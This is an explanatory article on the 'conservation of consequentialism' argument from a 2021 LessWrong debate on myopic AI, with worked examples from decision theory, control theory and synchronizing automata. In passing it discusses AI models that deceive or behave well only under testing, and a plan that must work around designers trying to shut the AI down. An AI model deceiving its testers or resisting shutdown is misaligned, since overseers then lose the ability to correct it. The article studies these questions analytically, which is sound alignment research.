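# Whether robustly achieving far-reaching goals requires reasoning about distant consequences: the conservation-of-consequentialism argument

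## What a consequentialist system is, and what counts as a distant consequence

The conservation-of-consequentialism argument comes from AI safety research and concerns how a system must work if it reliably achieves distant goals. Any plan for a far-off result runs into facts that the planner did not know at the start. A plan that succeeds however those facts turn out must use different actions in different cases, and working out which action suits which case takes reasoning about where the actions lead. This reasoning may happen in the system that acts, in the people who built it, or in some other process whose answers the system copies. According to the argument, a designer can move the reasoning from one of these places to another, but cannot remove it from all of them and still get the result. This is called conservation by analogy with energy in physics, which changes form without disappearing.

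The argument comes from a November 2021 exchange on the forum LessWrong. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposed making powerful AI safe by giving it a short-sighted kind of objective. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, asked how such a system could carry out a pivotal act, an action that changes the world enough to prevent later developers from causing an AI catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right, no system can achieve far-reaching results unless some part of it looks far ahead.

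Much of the disagreement depends on a few words, and the participants used some of them to mean different things.

### Two meanings of "consequentialist"

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that normative properties, such as whether an act is right, depend only on consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentialism*). Utilitarianism is the best-known version.

In AI safety, "consequentialist" describes how a system chooses and implies no moral judgment. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a consequentialist as something that does X because it predicts X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. In the entry's example, people go to the airport because they want to be in Oxford later. Arbital splits the ability into four parts: predicting or guessing the outcomes of different actions, ranking those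 outcomes, searching for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and outputting those actions. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does all four without having a moral theory. Holding the moral theory doesn't guarantee this way of choosing either, since a philosopher who believes that only consequences make acts right may still get through most of the day on habit.

Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a dialogue written to explain what Yudkowsky meant. One reader confused his use of "consequentialist" with the ethical theory, and asked in the comments why an AI would find it useful to judge the morality of actions by their consequences. A commenter replied that under the ethical theory, people should choose actions with *good* consequences, whereas Yudkowsky's consequentialist chooses actions with the consequences it *wants*. Somebody then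 suggested "goal-directed" as a less misleading word.

*‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies another meaning, the habit of making decisions by explicitly calculating utility and probability. The cognitive sense does not require any arithmetic. For example, Arbital counts a person as consequentialist if they throw a ball in the direction that their cerebellum predicts will knock a can off a stump.

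A commenter under *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI* complained that "consequentialist agent" mostly means what machine-learning researchers call a model-based reinforcement-learning agent, a system that learns from rewards and uses a model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will do. This translation is useful but a little narrow, since a chess program can search ahead using rules that a programmer wrote, without learning anything from rewards.

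### Catching a flight

An everyday example can illustrate most of the remaining terms. A traveller must reach an airport gate by noon. The route has three legs (a local train, an express and an airport shuttle), and the railway may cancel any of them. The traveller does not learn whether a leg is running until they reach the platform.

A plan specifies what to do in pursuit of a goal. The latent state is the set of facts that affect whether the plan works and that the traveller does not know when making it, such as whether each leg is running ("hidden circumstance" and "hidden problem" mean the same). With three legs that each either run or do not run, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible latent states. Decision theorists call this the *state*. In the umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the state is whether it rains, and the *act*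 is taking the umbrella or leaving it at home.

A fixed plan is a sequence of actions that the traveller carries out whatever she sees on the way, such as taking three particular trains in a set order. It gets her to the gate in exactly one of the eight states. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible series of observations. For example, she takes the coach if the express is off, and shares a taxi if the coach is also full.

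If the railway cancels each leg one day in ten, independently of the others, the fixed plan works with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Suppose the traveller instead has a policy with one substitute for each leg, and each substitute also fails one day in ten, independently of everything else. Both options for a given leg then fail only one day in a hundred, so she reaches the gate with probability 0.99³, or about 97 per cent.

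Robust success means reaching the goal in nearly all possible latent states, weighted by how likely they are. The policy comes much closer to this than the fixed plan. On a more reliable railway, the difference almost disappears, because if each leg fails only one day in a thousand, the fixed plan works 99.7 per cent of the time. Calling a system robustly successful therefore means little without specifying the range of circumstances.

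A policy need not involve any thinking on the day. The traveller could write it on a card before leaving home, with a branch for every combination of cancellations. The alternative is to take along a reasoner, a process that takes in observations and works out the next step as it goes. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who commented under Raemon's dialogue, described reasoners as a way to compress plans. An instruction to run experiments and digest the actual results is far shorter than a decision tree that covers every result the experiments might have had. Three yes-or-no observations give eight branches, which fit on the card, but thirty give more than a billion.

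Whoever writes the card, or improvises without one, needs a world model, which is internal information they can use to predict the effects of actions. The traveller's world model includes the timetable, the usual speed of the coach and the fact that gates close before planes leave. Having a world model is not enough to make a system a consequentialist. The station's information system holds much of the same information but doesn't use it to choose actions.

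A myopic system is one whose choices, or whose training, depend only on the immediate result of each step. A traveller who always boards whichever vehicle leaves soonest in the direction of the airport is myopic, and will sometimes sit on a slow bus while the express overtakes it. The word had other uses in the 2021 exchange. evhub meant a system whose objective concerns only the action it outputs, not what that action does to the world. Such a system can still reason about next year, as long as it isn't aiming to affect next year. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher in the thread, treated myopia as a property of problems. In the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, he called a problem non-myopic if it inherently requires doing things over long time horizons. He located the disagreement between Yudkowsky and evhub in whether a non-myopic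 problem can have a myopic solver.

### How far is far

A far-reaching or distant consequence is an effect separated from the action by much time or many intervening events. An effect can be distant by one measure and not the other. A time capsule may open fifty years after its burial with very little having happened to it in between. In a fast game of chess, a sacrifice may pay off within minutes, but only after twenty replies that the player could not be sure of. The conservation argument relies on the second kind of distance, because each intervening event is another point at which a hidden circumstance can upset the plan.

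A consequence can count as distant even if it is only hours or days away. Yudkowsky's example in the 2021 comments was the design of a nanosystem, machinery built at the scale of molecules, with coherent effects on the physical world over "hours and days". A vast number of physical events separate the design from the effect, and the designer cannot watch or correct them one by one.

Effects can also be distant because they occur in a different domain. Arbital describes the chess program as a consequentialist over a narrow domain, since it looks far into the future of the board but considers nothing else. A human player can also reason that the move will win the game and then the tournament, and that the prize money will pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. Arbital calls this ability cross-domain consequentialism. It is the kind that worries people about AI, because a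 system that has it can treat the world outside its task as a means to the task.

Distance in all these senses comes in degrees, so it is hard to say where the argument begins to apply. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky on these questions, raised a similar problem in a comment on Raemon's dialogue. He replaced the dialogue's example of curing cancer with a series of other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and pointed out that the argument has the same structure for each, although it plainly fails for chess. Anyone who applies it to a task between those extremes needs to explain why it works for that task when it fails for chess.

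### Choosing by outcomes without maximising expected utility

A consequentialist need not be an expected utility maximiser, the standard ideal of rational choice under uncertainty. An expected utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In the example from Arbital's *Expected utility agent*, an action with a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 20 and a 25 per cent chance each of outcomes worth 35 and 45 has an expected utility of 30.

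A system can reason about consequences without having a utility function. Arbital's list of four abilities requires it to rank outcomes, but not to assign them numbers. Arbital adds that a *coherent* agent needs a utility function, because forecasts are usually uncertain and a ranking alone does not settle how much risk to accept. But coherence is a standard for choosing well, and a system that falls short of it can still choose actions for the sake of their outcomes. LessWrong's entry on consequentialism states explicitly that an agent can evaluate actions by their consequences without obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions on preferences that guarantee a utility function.

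Suppose the traveller can take a taxi the whole way, which is expensive but certain to arrive, or a through train, which is cheap but runs only 95 days in 100. Arriving cheaply has a utility of 10, arriving by taxi 8, and missing the flight 0. The train averages 9.5, so an expected utility maximiser takes it. A more cautious traveller compares the worst outcome of each option and takes the taxi, and she would do so even if the train failed only one day in a million. Her rule also depends only on outcomes, but no finite utilities that rank the three outcomes in this order can reproduce it, because the train has the higher average whenever its risk of failure is small enough.

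*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses an even broader definition. Each available action comes with a lottery, a set of probabilities over outcomes, and behaviour is consequentialist if the list of lotteries alone determines how likely the agent is to take each action. An agent that picks the action with the expected value closest to 12 qualifies, as does one that always picks the same action. The second agent need not forecast anything, so this definition is far from Arbital's. The definition concerns behaviour, while the conservation argument is about what goes on inside the agent. A commenter on Arbital's page similarly warned that one can view any rational agent as an expected utility maximiser, although its internal architecture need not resemble one.

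### Reaching, forecasting and caring

Discussions of the argument tend to conflate three properties. A system *reaches* a distant outcome if its behaviour robustly brings that outcome about. It *forecasts* the outcome if, before acting, it represents what the action would lead to. It *cares* about the outcome if it chooses actions to bring it about, across situations and despite obstacles. Caring in this sense has nothing to do with feelings. An ordinary traveller does all three, so the differences are easy to miss.

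A company might instead train a program to write exactly what one travel agent would advise. Her clients nearly always catch their flights. To match her advice on a morning unlike any in its training data, the program may have to work out which connections will hold, just as she does. If so, it forecasts whether the client will catch the flight, and clients who follow its advice usually do. But if the agent is loyal to one coach firm and recommends it even when the coach is sure to be late, the program will predict that the client will miss the flight and recommend the coach anyway, because that is what she would have written. The program forecasts the outcome and usually helps bring it about, but it selects its advice to match hers, whether or not the client will catch the flight.

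evhub had a grander version of this in mind. His imitator would copy an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of themselves, and it would reason at length about the effects of its actions, only for the sake of producing the action that matches. A critic in the thread, dxu, objected that a faithful imitator of something deceptive would deceive too. evhub agreed, and answered that developers should pick something else to imitate. The example establishes that forecasting and caring are different properties; whether they would stay apart in a very capable system is a harder matter.

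A system can also, seemingly, reach an outcome without forecasting it. Arbital labels natural selection "pseudoconsequentialist" because it designs organisms that reproduce, even though it has no explicit model or forecast. Definitions that mention only behaviour don't capture this difference. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, which a system could do with or without forecasts.

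The conservation argument holds that if a system's plans robustly bring about chosen distant outcomes, then the system, or something behind it, has worked out where actions lead. This doesn't show that the system cares about those outcomes or would keep pursuing them if its instructions changed. That would take a further argument, for instance that systems able to find routes to a distant outcome also tend to be disposed to take them. The argument's name makes this step easy to miss, because a consequentialist in Arbital's sense both forecasts an outcome and prefers it, while the conservation claim is only about forecasting.

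## The 2021 exchange and the argument step by step

Evan Hubinger (evhub) published his post on 16 November 2021 in response to a recent discussion in which Yudkowsky had been pessimistic about the chances of controlling advanced AI. Hubinger was fairly pessimistic too, but he thought researchers could still succeed with existing machine-learning methods, which is what "prosaic" means in his title.

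His plan had eight steps. Researchers would first describe a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from a powerful AI and would never act deceptively. His best guess for this class was myopic agents. Researchers would then build tools to check whether a model belongs to the class and apply them early in training, before the model is capable of deception. Next, they would find a training procedure that never takes the model out of the class. Ordinary testing could then find the remaining faults, because a model that doesn't deceive won't behave well just for the test. Finally, the leading AI company would adopt the method, its competitors would copy it, and the resulting systems would help end the period in which a careless developer could build a dangerous AI.

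In a footnote, evhub argued that an agent that cares only about its next action could still run a company or design a complicated machine by imitating a process that does think far ahead. His usual example was HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person consults many copies of themselves.

evhub expected the checking tools to be the hardest part. Yudkowsky thought the plan failed at its first step. He compared the other seven to talking about what to do after belling the cat, from the fable in which the mice agree that the cat should wear a bell and none of them can put it on.

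### Yudkowsky's objection

As a test case, Yudkowsky asked how a myopic system could design a nanosystem, whose good effects come long after the design is finished. He thought it made no difference whether the AI looked like a myopic version of HCH on the inside, just as it makes no difference that no single transistor in an AI contains a model of the future. In his view, the foresight is in the work of solving the problem, whichever parts do that work.

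The comparison with transistors is a good reply to anyone who infers that a system is short-sighted because its parts are. A chess computer is made of switches, none of which represents a chess position, but it still looks many moves ahead.

But evhub answered that he had not made this inference. He had in mind a single powerful optimiser that would reason about the effects of its actions only in order to match what HCH would do. He accepted the nanosystem as the test case and agreed that its design must have distant good consequences.

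### "Some kind of conservation law"

A third participant, TekhneMakre, introduced the idea of a conservation law in a reply to evhub. TekhneMakre took Yudkowsky to be positing "some kind of conservation law", namely that if an AI's plans would succeed in having specifically chosen far-reaching consequences, the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences.

Two of the conditions in this sentence are easy to overlook. The consequences must be *specifically chosen*, which excludes accidents, such as when a dropped match burns down a city without anybody reasoning about it. The plans must also succeed *if implemented*, so the law covers an AI that only prints out a design for people to build.

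TekhneMakre then guessed how Yudkowsky was applying the law. Suppose someone connects many myopic reasoners into a large assemblage that outputs far-reaching plans. Either the reasoners were not really myopic, or the assemblage as a whole is a far-sighted reasoner and the myopic ones are only the material it runs on, like transistors. Yudkowsky quoted both the law and this application and replied, "Endorsed."

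The conservation law is therefore a reader's reconstruction that Yudkowsky accepted, and he never stated it as a theorem. TekhneMakre hedged it with "something like" and "I'm guessing", and neither writer defined "far-reaching" or "reasoning" or offered a proof. TekhneMakre also claimed that reasoning about far-reaching consequences will by default aim at the wrong consequences, and that it involves "summoning a dangerous reasoner". Yudkowsky's reply did not quote those claims, so his endorsement does not cover them, and they need separate arguments.

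TekhneMakre also asked where the foresight in HCH comes from. If the person reasons about the distant future at each step, then a system that imitates the person is also far-sighted. If nobody does so at any step, it is unclear where the whole system's foresight comes from.

evhub replied that he agreed with the law too. He objected only to the application, since he was "not proposing any sort of assemblage of reasoners" and did not know where the idea had come from. TekhneMakre pointed to the post itself, which recommended "careful recursion" as a way to turn far-sighted objectives into myopic ones. evhub explained that the recursion was in the thing the model would imitate, and that the model would be a single optimiser.

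### Myopic solvers and non-myopic problems

John Wentworth thought the argument about assemblages missed the point. He treated myopia as a property of problems and attributed two claims to Yudkowsky: that a good pivotal act is probably a non-myopic problem, and that a myopic solver cannot solve a non-myopic problem unless the problem is trivial. On this framing, the problem requires the same foresight whether a developer builds the solver from one optimiser or a million small reasoners.

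Wentworth also predicted the next two replies. evhub would say that the myopic solver could output whatever HCH would output. Yudkowsky would answer that the foresight was now "wrapped up somewhere else", in HCH, and that HCH was now the dangerous part or, more realistically, wasn't capable enough. evhub confirmed the first prediction. He accepted that a pivotal act is a non-myopic problem but said that a myopic solver could still solve it. He also agreed that HCH was probably not capable enough, and suggested replacing it with a more powerful objective.

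The commenter dxu, arguing on behalf of an imagined Yudkowsky, compared such replacements to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine. Extra gears make the step that violates physics harder to find, but don't remove it. Similarly, dxu argued that either the model is too short-sighted to capture the useful part of the process it imitates, or it captures the whole process, including whatever made that process dangerous.

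Edouard Harris, another commenter, restated the proposal with a clever and trustworthy person, Bob, in place of HCH. Developers train a model to imitate Bob and run it a million times faster than a human brain, so that it can spend a million subjective years on the problem. Harris noted that this copy would still be "a full-blown consequentialist", because Bob is one, and that myopic training would only prevent the copying from introducing new risks. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could make a faithful enough copy in time, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone. evhub accepted this as an objection to plain imitation, since a model trained to behave like Bob might have goals of its own that merely happen to produce similar behaviour, whereas he wanted a system that would really be trying to imitate.

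Much of the confusion came from the word "myopic". Later in the thread, TekhneMakre distinguished five possible meanings and considered which would apply to a system that imitates HCH, or simply imitates evhub.

| Kind of myopia | A system has it if ... | Would the imitator have it, in TekhneMakre's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | its training rewards only the task at hand, and never a sacrifice now for reward in a later episode | Yes |
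| Objective | scoring its output takes no understanding of far-reaching consequences | No |
| Behaviour | its outputs do not successfully aim at far-reaching results | No |
| Thought | it uses no understanding of far-reaching consequences when it reasons | Not by default |
| Values | it pursues no particular far-reaching consequences | Not by default |

The conservation law implies that a system whose behaviour successfully aims at distant results cannot be myopic in its thinking. evhub did not dispute this, and wrote that any competitive myopic agent would have to understand fully how to do long-term, non-myopic reasoning. He was defending myopia in an agent's values, not in its thinking. When TekhneMakre argued that a system able to understand far-reaching consequences is liable to start pursuing some of them, he agreed "by default but not by necessity".

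To show that the combination is possible, evhub cited LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent assumes that its choices cannot influence other agents. Joe Collman, another commenter, doubted that such an agent could do anything useful. He argued that to imitate HCH it would have to simulate people or something like them, and that it would reason badly about those parts of its simulation because it would assume that nothing it changed could affect them. Richard Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. evhub replied that training on imitation alone would probably go wrong, and that his first step described only the kind of agent to aim for, while the later steps dealt with how to produce one.

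The two sides disagreed about whether a system can reason about the distant future without developing goals about it. The conservation law does not settle that question, and they did not disagree about the law itself.

### Two roads to a shop

Nobody in the 2021 thread explained why the law should be true. About a year later, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, tried to do so in a new comment. He began by claiming that any planning process that robustly succeeds must behave differently when different latent problems are present. For example, suppose he wants to reach a shop even if one of the two roads there is closed. His plan must somehow behave differently depending on which road is closed.

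Turner then applied this to pivotal acts. He argued that such an act requires a complicated plan with many possible latent problems, so any process that robustly carries it out must behave differently when each problem is present. One of his examples was the AI's designers trying to shut it down. He concluded that robustly carrying out a pivotal act requires "some kind of" reasoning about far-reaching consequences. evhub agreed again, and added that this was "orthogonal to myopia as I use the term".

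Turner's comment is only a few lines long, and there is a gap just before its conclusion. He argues that the process must *behave differently* in different circumstances, and then concludes that it must *reason*. Thermostats also behave differently in different circumstances. With the missing steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. Robust success needs different behaviour in different latent states.
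2. Getting those differences right takes information about what each action leads to.
3. Reasoning about far-reaching consequences must have produced that information.
4. This reasoning happens in the AI.

If all four premises are true, an AI that robustly achieves far-reaching goals must itself forecast far-reaching consequences. The first three alone imply the conservation claim, that reasoning about distant consequences must occur somewhere in the process. Turner explicitly argued only for the first.

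### Behaving differently without forecasting

We can determine mathematically whether robust success needs different behaviour in different latent states by listing the states and checking whether any fixed plan works in all of them. Information theory and planning theory contain general results of this kind. Turner's trip has two latent states, road A closed and road B closed. Each road is closed in one of them, so no fixed plan that commits to a single road is robust. If there were a third road that never closed, a fixed plan to take it would be enough.

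But the driver can also follow the rule "try road A, and if it is closed, turn back and take road B". This rule gets him to the shop in both states and makes him behave differently in each, as the first premise requires. He only has to recognise a barrier when he reaches one, not predict which road is closed. The first premise can therefore be true of a system that hardly forecasts at all, so the case for far-reaching reasoning depends on the other three premises.

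### Where the driver's information comes from

The driver's rule does contain some information about consequences, since it assumes that both roads go to the shop. If road B went to a quarry, the same rule would fail whenever road A was closed. This supports the second premise, but a driver without that information could also succeed by trying roads until he saw the shop. How well that works depends on how soon he notices a mistake and whether he can undo it.

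Suppose the journey has ten forks with two roads at each, and only one combination of turnings reaches the shop. If every wrong road ends at a barrier within sight of the fork, the driver needs one attempt half the time and two attempts otherwise. That averages 1.5 attempts per fork, or 15 for the whole journey. If he discovers a mistake only at the end of the route, he must search 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete routes and needs about 512 attempts on average. If he cannot turn back, he gets one attempt and has one chance in 1,024.

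Trial and error can therefore replace information about consequences when feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm. It becomes hopeless when feedback comes late, and a single uninformed attempt is even worse. Yudkowsky's nanosystem resembles a single attempt if flaws in the design appear only after release, although a designer who can test prototypes can still retry to some extent. Theorems showing that a model of the environment can be recovered from an agent's successful behaviour bear on the second premise, as do examples of simple rules that succeed in complicated environments.

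The third premise concerns where the information came from. Somebody may have studied a map and worked out that road B would do as a substitute. Or the driver's family may have tried different roads over generations and kept the habits that got them home. In the second case, the rule is just as good, although no one forecast anything. Evidence about evolution and learned habits is relevant because it concerns whether selection among past attempts can produce information that would otherwise take foresight. Such selection needs many attempts under conditions like those the system will face later, so it is least convincing as a source of plans for situations that have never arisen.

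The premise also depends on how broadly one uses the word "reasoning". Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what counts as consequentialism in transcribed conversations from late 2021. Yudkowsky described it as "navigating a path through time" and complained that other people recognised it only when a mind explicitly thinks, in language, about what an action would lead to. Ngo raised the instinct not to kill, which people who have it often don't see as a means to an end, even though evolution optimised such concepts into existence. Yudkowsky answered that the instinct still fits people's consequentialist structure, but that they have poor insight into that structure.

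He is surely right that forecasting need not be verbal. But if any behaviour that steers reliably towards a result counts as reasoning about consequences, then no reliable system could be a counterexample, and the conservation law is true by definition. Engineers also couldn't use it to decide what to look for inside a system. The law is testable only if "reasoning" means something, such as forecasting, that a successful system could lack.

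### Whether the AI has to do the reasoning

Even if achieving a far-reaching goal requires reasoning about distant consequences, the system that acts need not do that reasoning. A driver can follow directions that a friend worked out earlier. TekhneMakre's sentence puts the reasoning in the AI, whereas Wentworth's "wrapped up somewhere else" allows it to be anywhere in the process. Thought experiments can show where the reasoning could be. To find out where it is in an actual system, researchers have to look for forecasts inside trained networks, or test whether training on immediate results alone can produce long-range success.

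Donald Hobson, a commenter in the 2021 thread, described a way to keep the long-range planning out of the AI in Yudkowsky's test case. In his scenario, which assumes unlimited computing power, engineers program a simulation of quantum physics with an interface that lets them see and move atoms. The computer then tries every arrangement of 100 atoms in a box one nanometre wide and picks the one that transfers torque most efficiently. Similar searches find the smallest working logic gate. The engineers then rebuild an existing microprocessor design from these gates, at a much smaller size. The computer does a great deal of searching, but each search covers only a tiny component, and Hobson noted that any long-term planning about the real world comes from the humans.

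In this scheme, people still reason about what the finished machine will do, so the conservation claim holds but the fourth premise fails. Hobson accepted that the searches have to stay small, because one that covered a trillion atoms might find an arrangement that is itself an optimiser. He advised deleting any result that looked like a computer. He also thought that a large enough team of clever people could probably design nanotechnology without an AI, and that the question was how much an AI could help. Under his restrictions, the AI can help the engineers find parts much faster, but they have to work out for themselves what the assembled machine will do over the following hours and days.

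## When a plan must respond to hidden circumstances: results from information and planning theory

Turner's first premise was that any process that robustly succeeds must behave differently in different latent states. Whether this holds for a given task depends on which fixed plans work in which states.

For each latent state s, let W(s) be the set of fixed plans that reach the goal when s is the actual state. One fixed plan is enough if and only if some plan belongs to all of these sets. On Turner's trip to the shop, no route belongs to both sets.

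All the sets must share a member, and overlap between every pair does not guarantee this. Suppose a patient has one of three infections and a doctor can give only one drug. Drug A cures infections 1 and 2, drug B cures 2 and 3, and drug C cures 1 and 3. Any two infections share a drug, but no drug cures all three, so the doctor needs a test to be sure of a cure. If the infections are equally common, without a test she can cure at most two patients in three on average. The best fixed plan is the one that succeeds in the states with the highest total probability, and the premise fails whenever that total is close to one, as on a very reliable railway.

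### How much a controller must observe

The oldest general result here is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator faces one of D possible disturbances and picks one of R possible responses to keep the outcome the same. Ashby assumed that under any one response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. The regulator must use some response for at least D/R of the disturbances, and each of these leads to a different outcome, so it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. To guarantee a single outcome, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

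Suppose a lamp in a closed box is on or off with equal probability, and a controller has to leave it off. The controller can press a button that toggles the lamp, or do nothing. The right action therefore depends on one hidden bit, whether the lamp is on. A controller that can see the lamp always succeeds by pressing only when it is on, but one that cannot see it succeeds half the time whatever it does.

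Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, used an equivalent example to illustrate a more precise theorem. They measured uncertainty by entropy. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, k independent fair coins have k bits, and something certain has none. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. If X is the initial state and C is the controller's action, the theorem is:

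ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy between the initial and final states, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without observing the state, given the most favorable probability distribution over initial states.

In the lamp example, ΔH_blind is zero because pressing the button and doing nothing both leave two possibilities, as before. A controller that senses the lamp's state has one bit of mutual information and removes one bit of entropy, which is exactly the limit. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the lamp ends up on one time in ten. That leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, equal to the information its sensor supplies.

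Now suppose there are k lamps, each with its own button, and the goal is to leave them all off. Any fixed set of presses turns the 2ᵏ equally likely starting patterns into 2ᵏ equally likely final patterns, so blind control still removes no entropy and succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ. A controller that sees j of the lamps can remove j bits and succeed with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻ʲ. With twenty lamps, a blind controller succeeds about once in a million attempts, one that sees ten can succeed once in 1,024, and one that sees all twenty can always succeed.

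*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, says the main idea of the proof is to group together the cases in which the controller chooses the same action. Within each group the action is fixed, so the controller does no better than a blind one that started with only those states, and it removes at most ΔH_blind of uncertainty. Any further reduction comes from sorting the states into groups, which reduces uncertainty by I(X; C) on average. Pooling the outcomes of the different groups can only add uncertainty.

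The theorem often gives only a weak lower bound on how much a controller observed. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, the post that the walkthrough continues, describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the output is five zeros; otherwise it is the computer's string. The best blind guess lowers the output's entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees four of the bits lowers it to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. Since ΔH_blind is 1 for this game, the theorem implies only that this player had at least 1.17 bits of information, though the player actually had 4.

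The estimate is more accurate in a harsher version of the game, where a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one, so blind play can never reduce the entropy. If the computer uses only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits, which matches the theorem's figure.

None of this shows that the controller forecasts anything. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares earplugs, which muffle sound without detecting it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave. The headphones' output carries a lot of information about the sound, as the theorem requires of anything that outperforms every blind method. But they need not represent what would happen if they played a different wave. *Proof Explained* leaves it as an open problem whether a similar theorem could detect a model of how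 the environment responds to actions, not just information about its current state. Touchette and Lloyd's result is therefore good evidence for the first premise in cases like the lamps, but has little bearing on the other three premises.

### What one bit of observation can unlock

John Wentworth, who had taken part in the 2021 exchange, later asked how many bits of optimisation a system can gain from one bit of observation. He used "optimisation" to mean how precisely the system can steer the outcome towards a given goal. He first guessed that each observed bit would add at most one bit of optimisation.

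The guess was wrong. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) answered "arbitrarily many", using a rule under which an action has its full effect only if its first bits match the observation, as with a lock. Suppose 1,000 switches in random positions sit behind a door that opens if its handle is turned the right way, left or right, and jams otherwise. A controller that doesn't know the right way gets in half the time and removes 500 bits of entropy on average. One that knows gets in every time and removes 1,000. The single bit of observation therefore adds 500 bits, and the gain grows without limit as switches are added.

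This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their definition of ΔH_blind lets the blind controller start from whatever probabilities suit it best, including ones under which the handle always turns left. It can then set all 1,000 switches without observing anything, so ΔH_blind is at least 1,000. The definition must allow this choice. *Proof Explained* shows that the inequality becomes false if the blind controller has to start from the same probabilities as the controller that can see.

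For robust success, the probability of reaching the goal matters more than the number of bits removed, and a simple limit does apply to that probability. A controller that receives k yes-or-no observations can follow at most 2ᵏ different sequences of actions. If the best fixed plan succeeds with probability p, each sequence succeeds with probability at most p, so the probability that at least one of them would succeed is at most 2ᵏ × p. Raising the probability of success from p to q therefore takes at least log₂(q/p) bits of observation.

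The door needs one bit by this measure, and the twenty lamps need twenty. The traveller who raised her chance of catching a flight from 73 to 97 per cent needed less than half a bit, which means only that she must have been ready to follow at least two different sequences of actions. Reliability alone is therefore weak evidence that a system responds to much about its circumstances, but the evidence is strong when the best fixed plan would almost never have worked.

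### Fixed plans that work from every starting point

Suppose the lamp has a switch with a marked "off" position instead of a button. Moving the switch to "off" leaves the lamp off whether or not it was on before, so the controller doesn't need to observe the lamp first. Ashby's assumption fails here because the same response leads to the same outcome under two different disturbances, the lamp starting on and the lamp starting off.

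Merging can also happen in less obvious ways. For example, suppose a machine has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and two actions. Action a moves it to the next position, and from 3 back to 0. Action b moves it from 3 to 0 and otherwise does nothing. An operator who cannot see the machine wants it to end in position 0 and performs b, then a three times, then b, then a three times, then b.

| Starting position | after b | after aaa | after b | after aaa | after b |
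|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first b merges position 3 with position 0, which leaves three possibilities. Three a's move every possibility back by one place, so that 0 becomes 3 and the next b can merge another pair. After nine actions only one possibility is left, so the operator knows where the machine is without having looked. The plan did not need to respond to the hidden state, so the first premise is false for this task.

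Computer scientists call such a sequence a reset word. The machine comes from a series that Jan Černý introduced. As *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (2025) records, he proved that the shortest reset word for the version with n positions has (n − 1)² letters, or nine when n is 4. Černý's conjecture, still unproved, is that no machine with n states that has a reset word needs a longer one.

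Not every machine has a reset word. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026), a survey of open problems, notes that a machine has one exactly when every pair of its states can be merged by some sequence of actions. A computer can check this in time that grows with the square of the number of states. If every action is reversible, as pressing the lamp's button is, different states always lead to different states, so they never merge and there is no reset word.

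Reset words are common, though. Szykuła reports that a machine with two actions and randomly chosen transitions has one with high probability, and that Chapuy and Perarnau proved that the shortest one usually has length at most of the order of √n log n for a machine with n states. In computer experiments with up to 10,000 states, the average length of the shortest reset word appeared to grow in proportion to √n.

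That doesn't establish that most hidden circumstances need no response, because even when a reset word exists, carrying it out could take far longer than looking at the machine. The number n counts complete states of the machine, and it doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact. A machine described by 60 such facts has 2⁶⁰ states, and the square root of that is about a billion. Random transitions are also a poor model of most real tasks, in which actions usually change a few things and leave the rest alone.

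Factories use the same principle on physical objects. Parts arrive on an assembly line at unknown angles and have to face the same way before a machine can fit them. Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, considered flat parts whose outline is a polygon, ignoring any dents. A gripper closes on the part, which turns until it settles between the jaws, so a wide range of starting angles leads to the same final angle. The gripper then rotates by a calculated amount and closes again. Goldberg proved that every such part has a sequence of these actions that is guaranteed to orient it, up to symmetry (a plain square looks the same after a quarter turn). He also gave an algorithm that finds the shortest sequence in time of order n² log n for a polygon with n corners.

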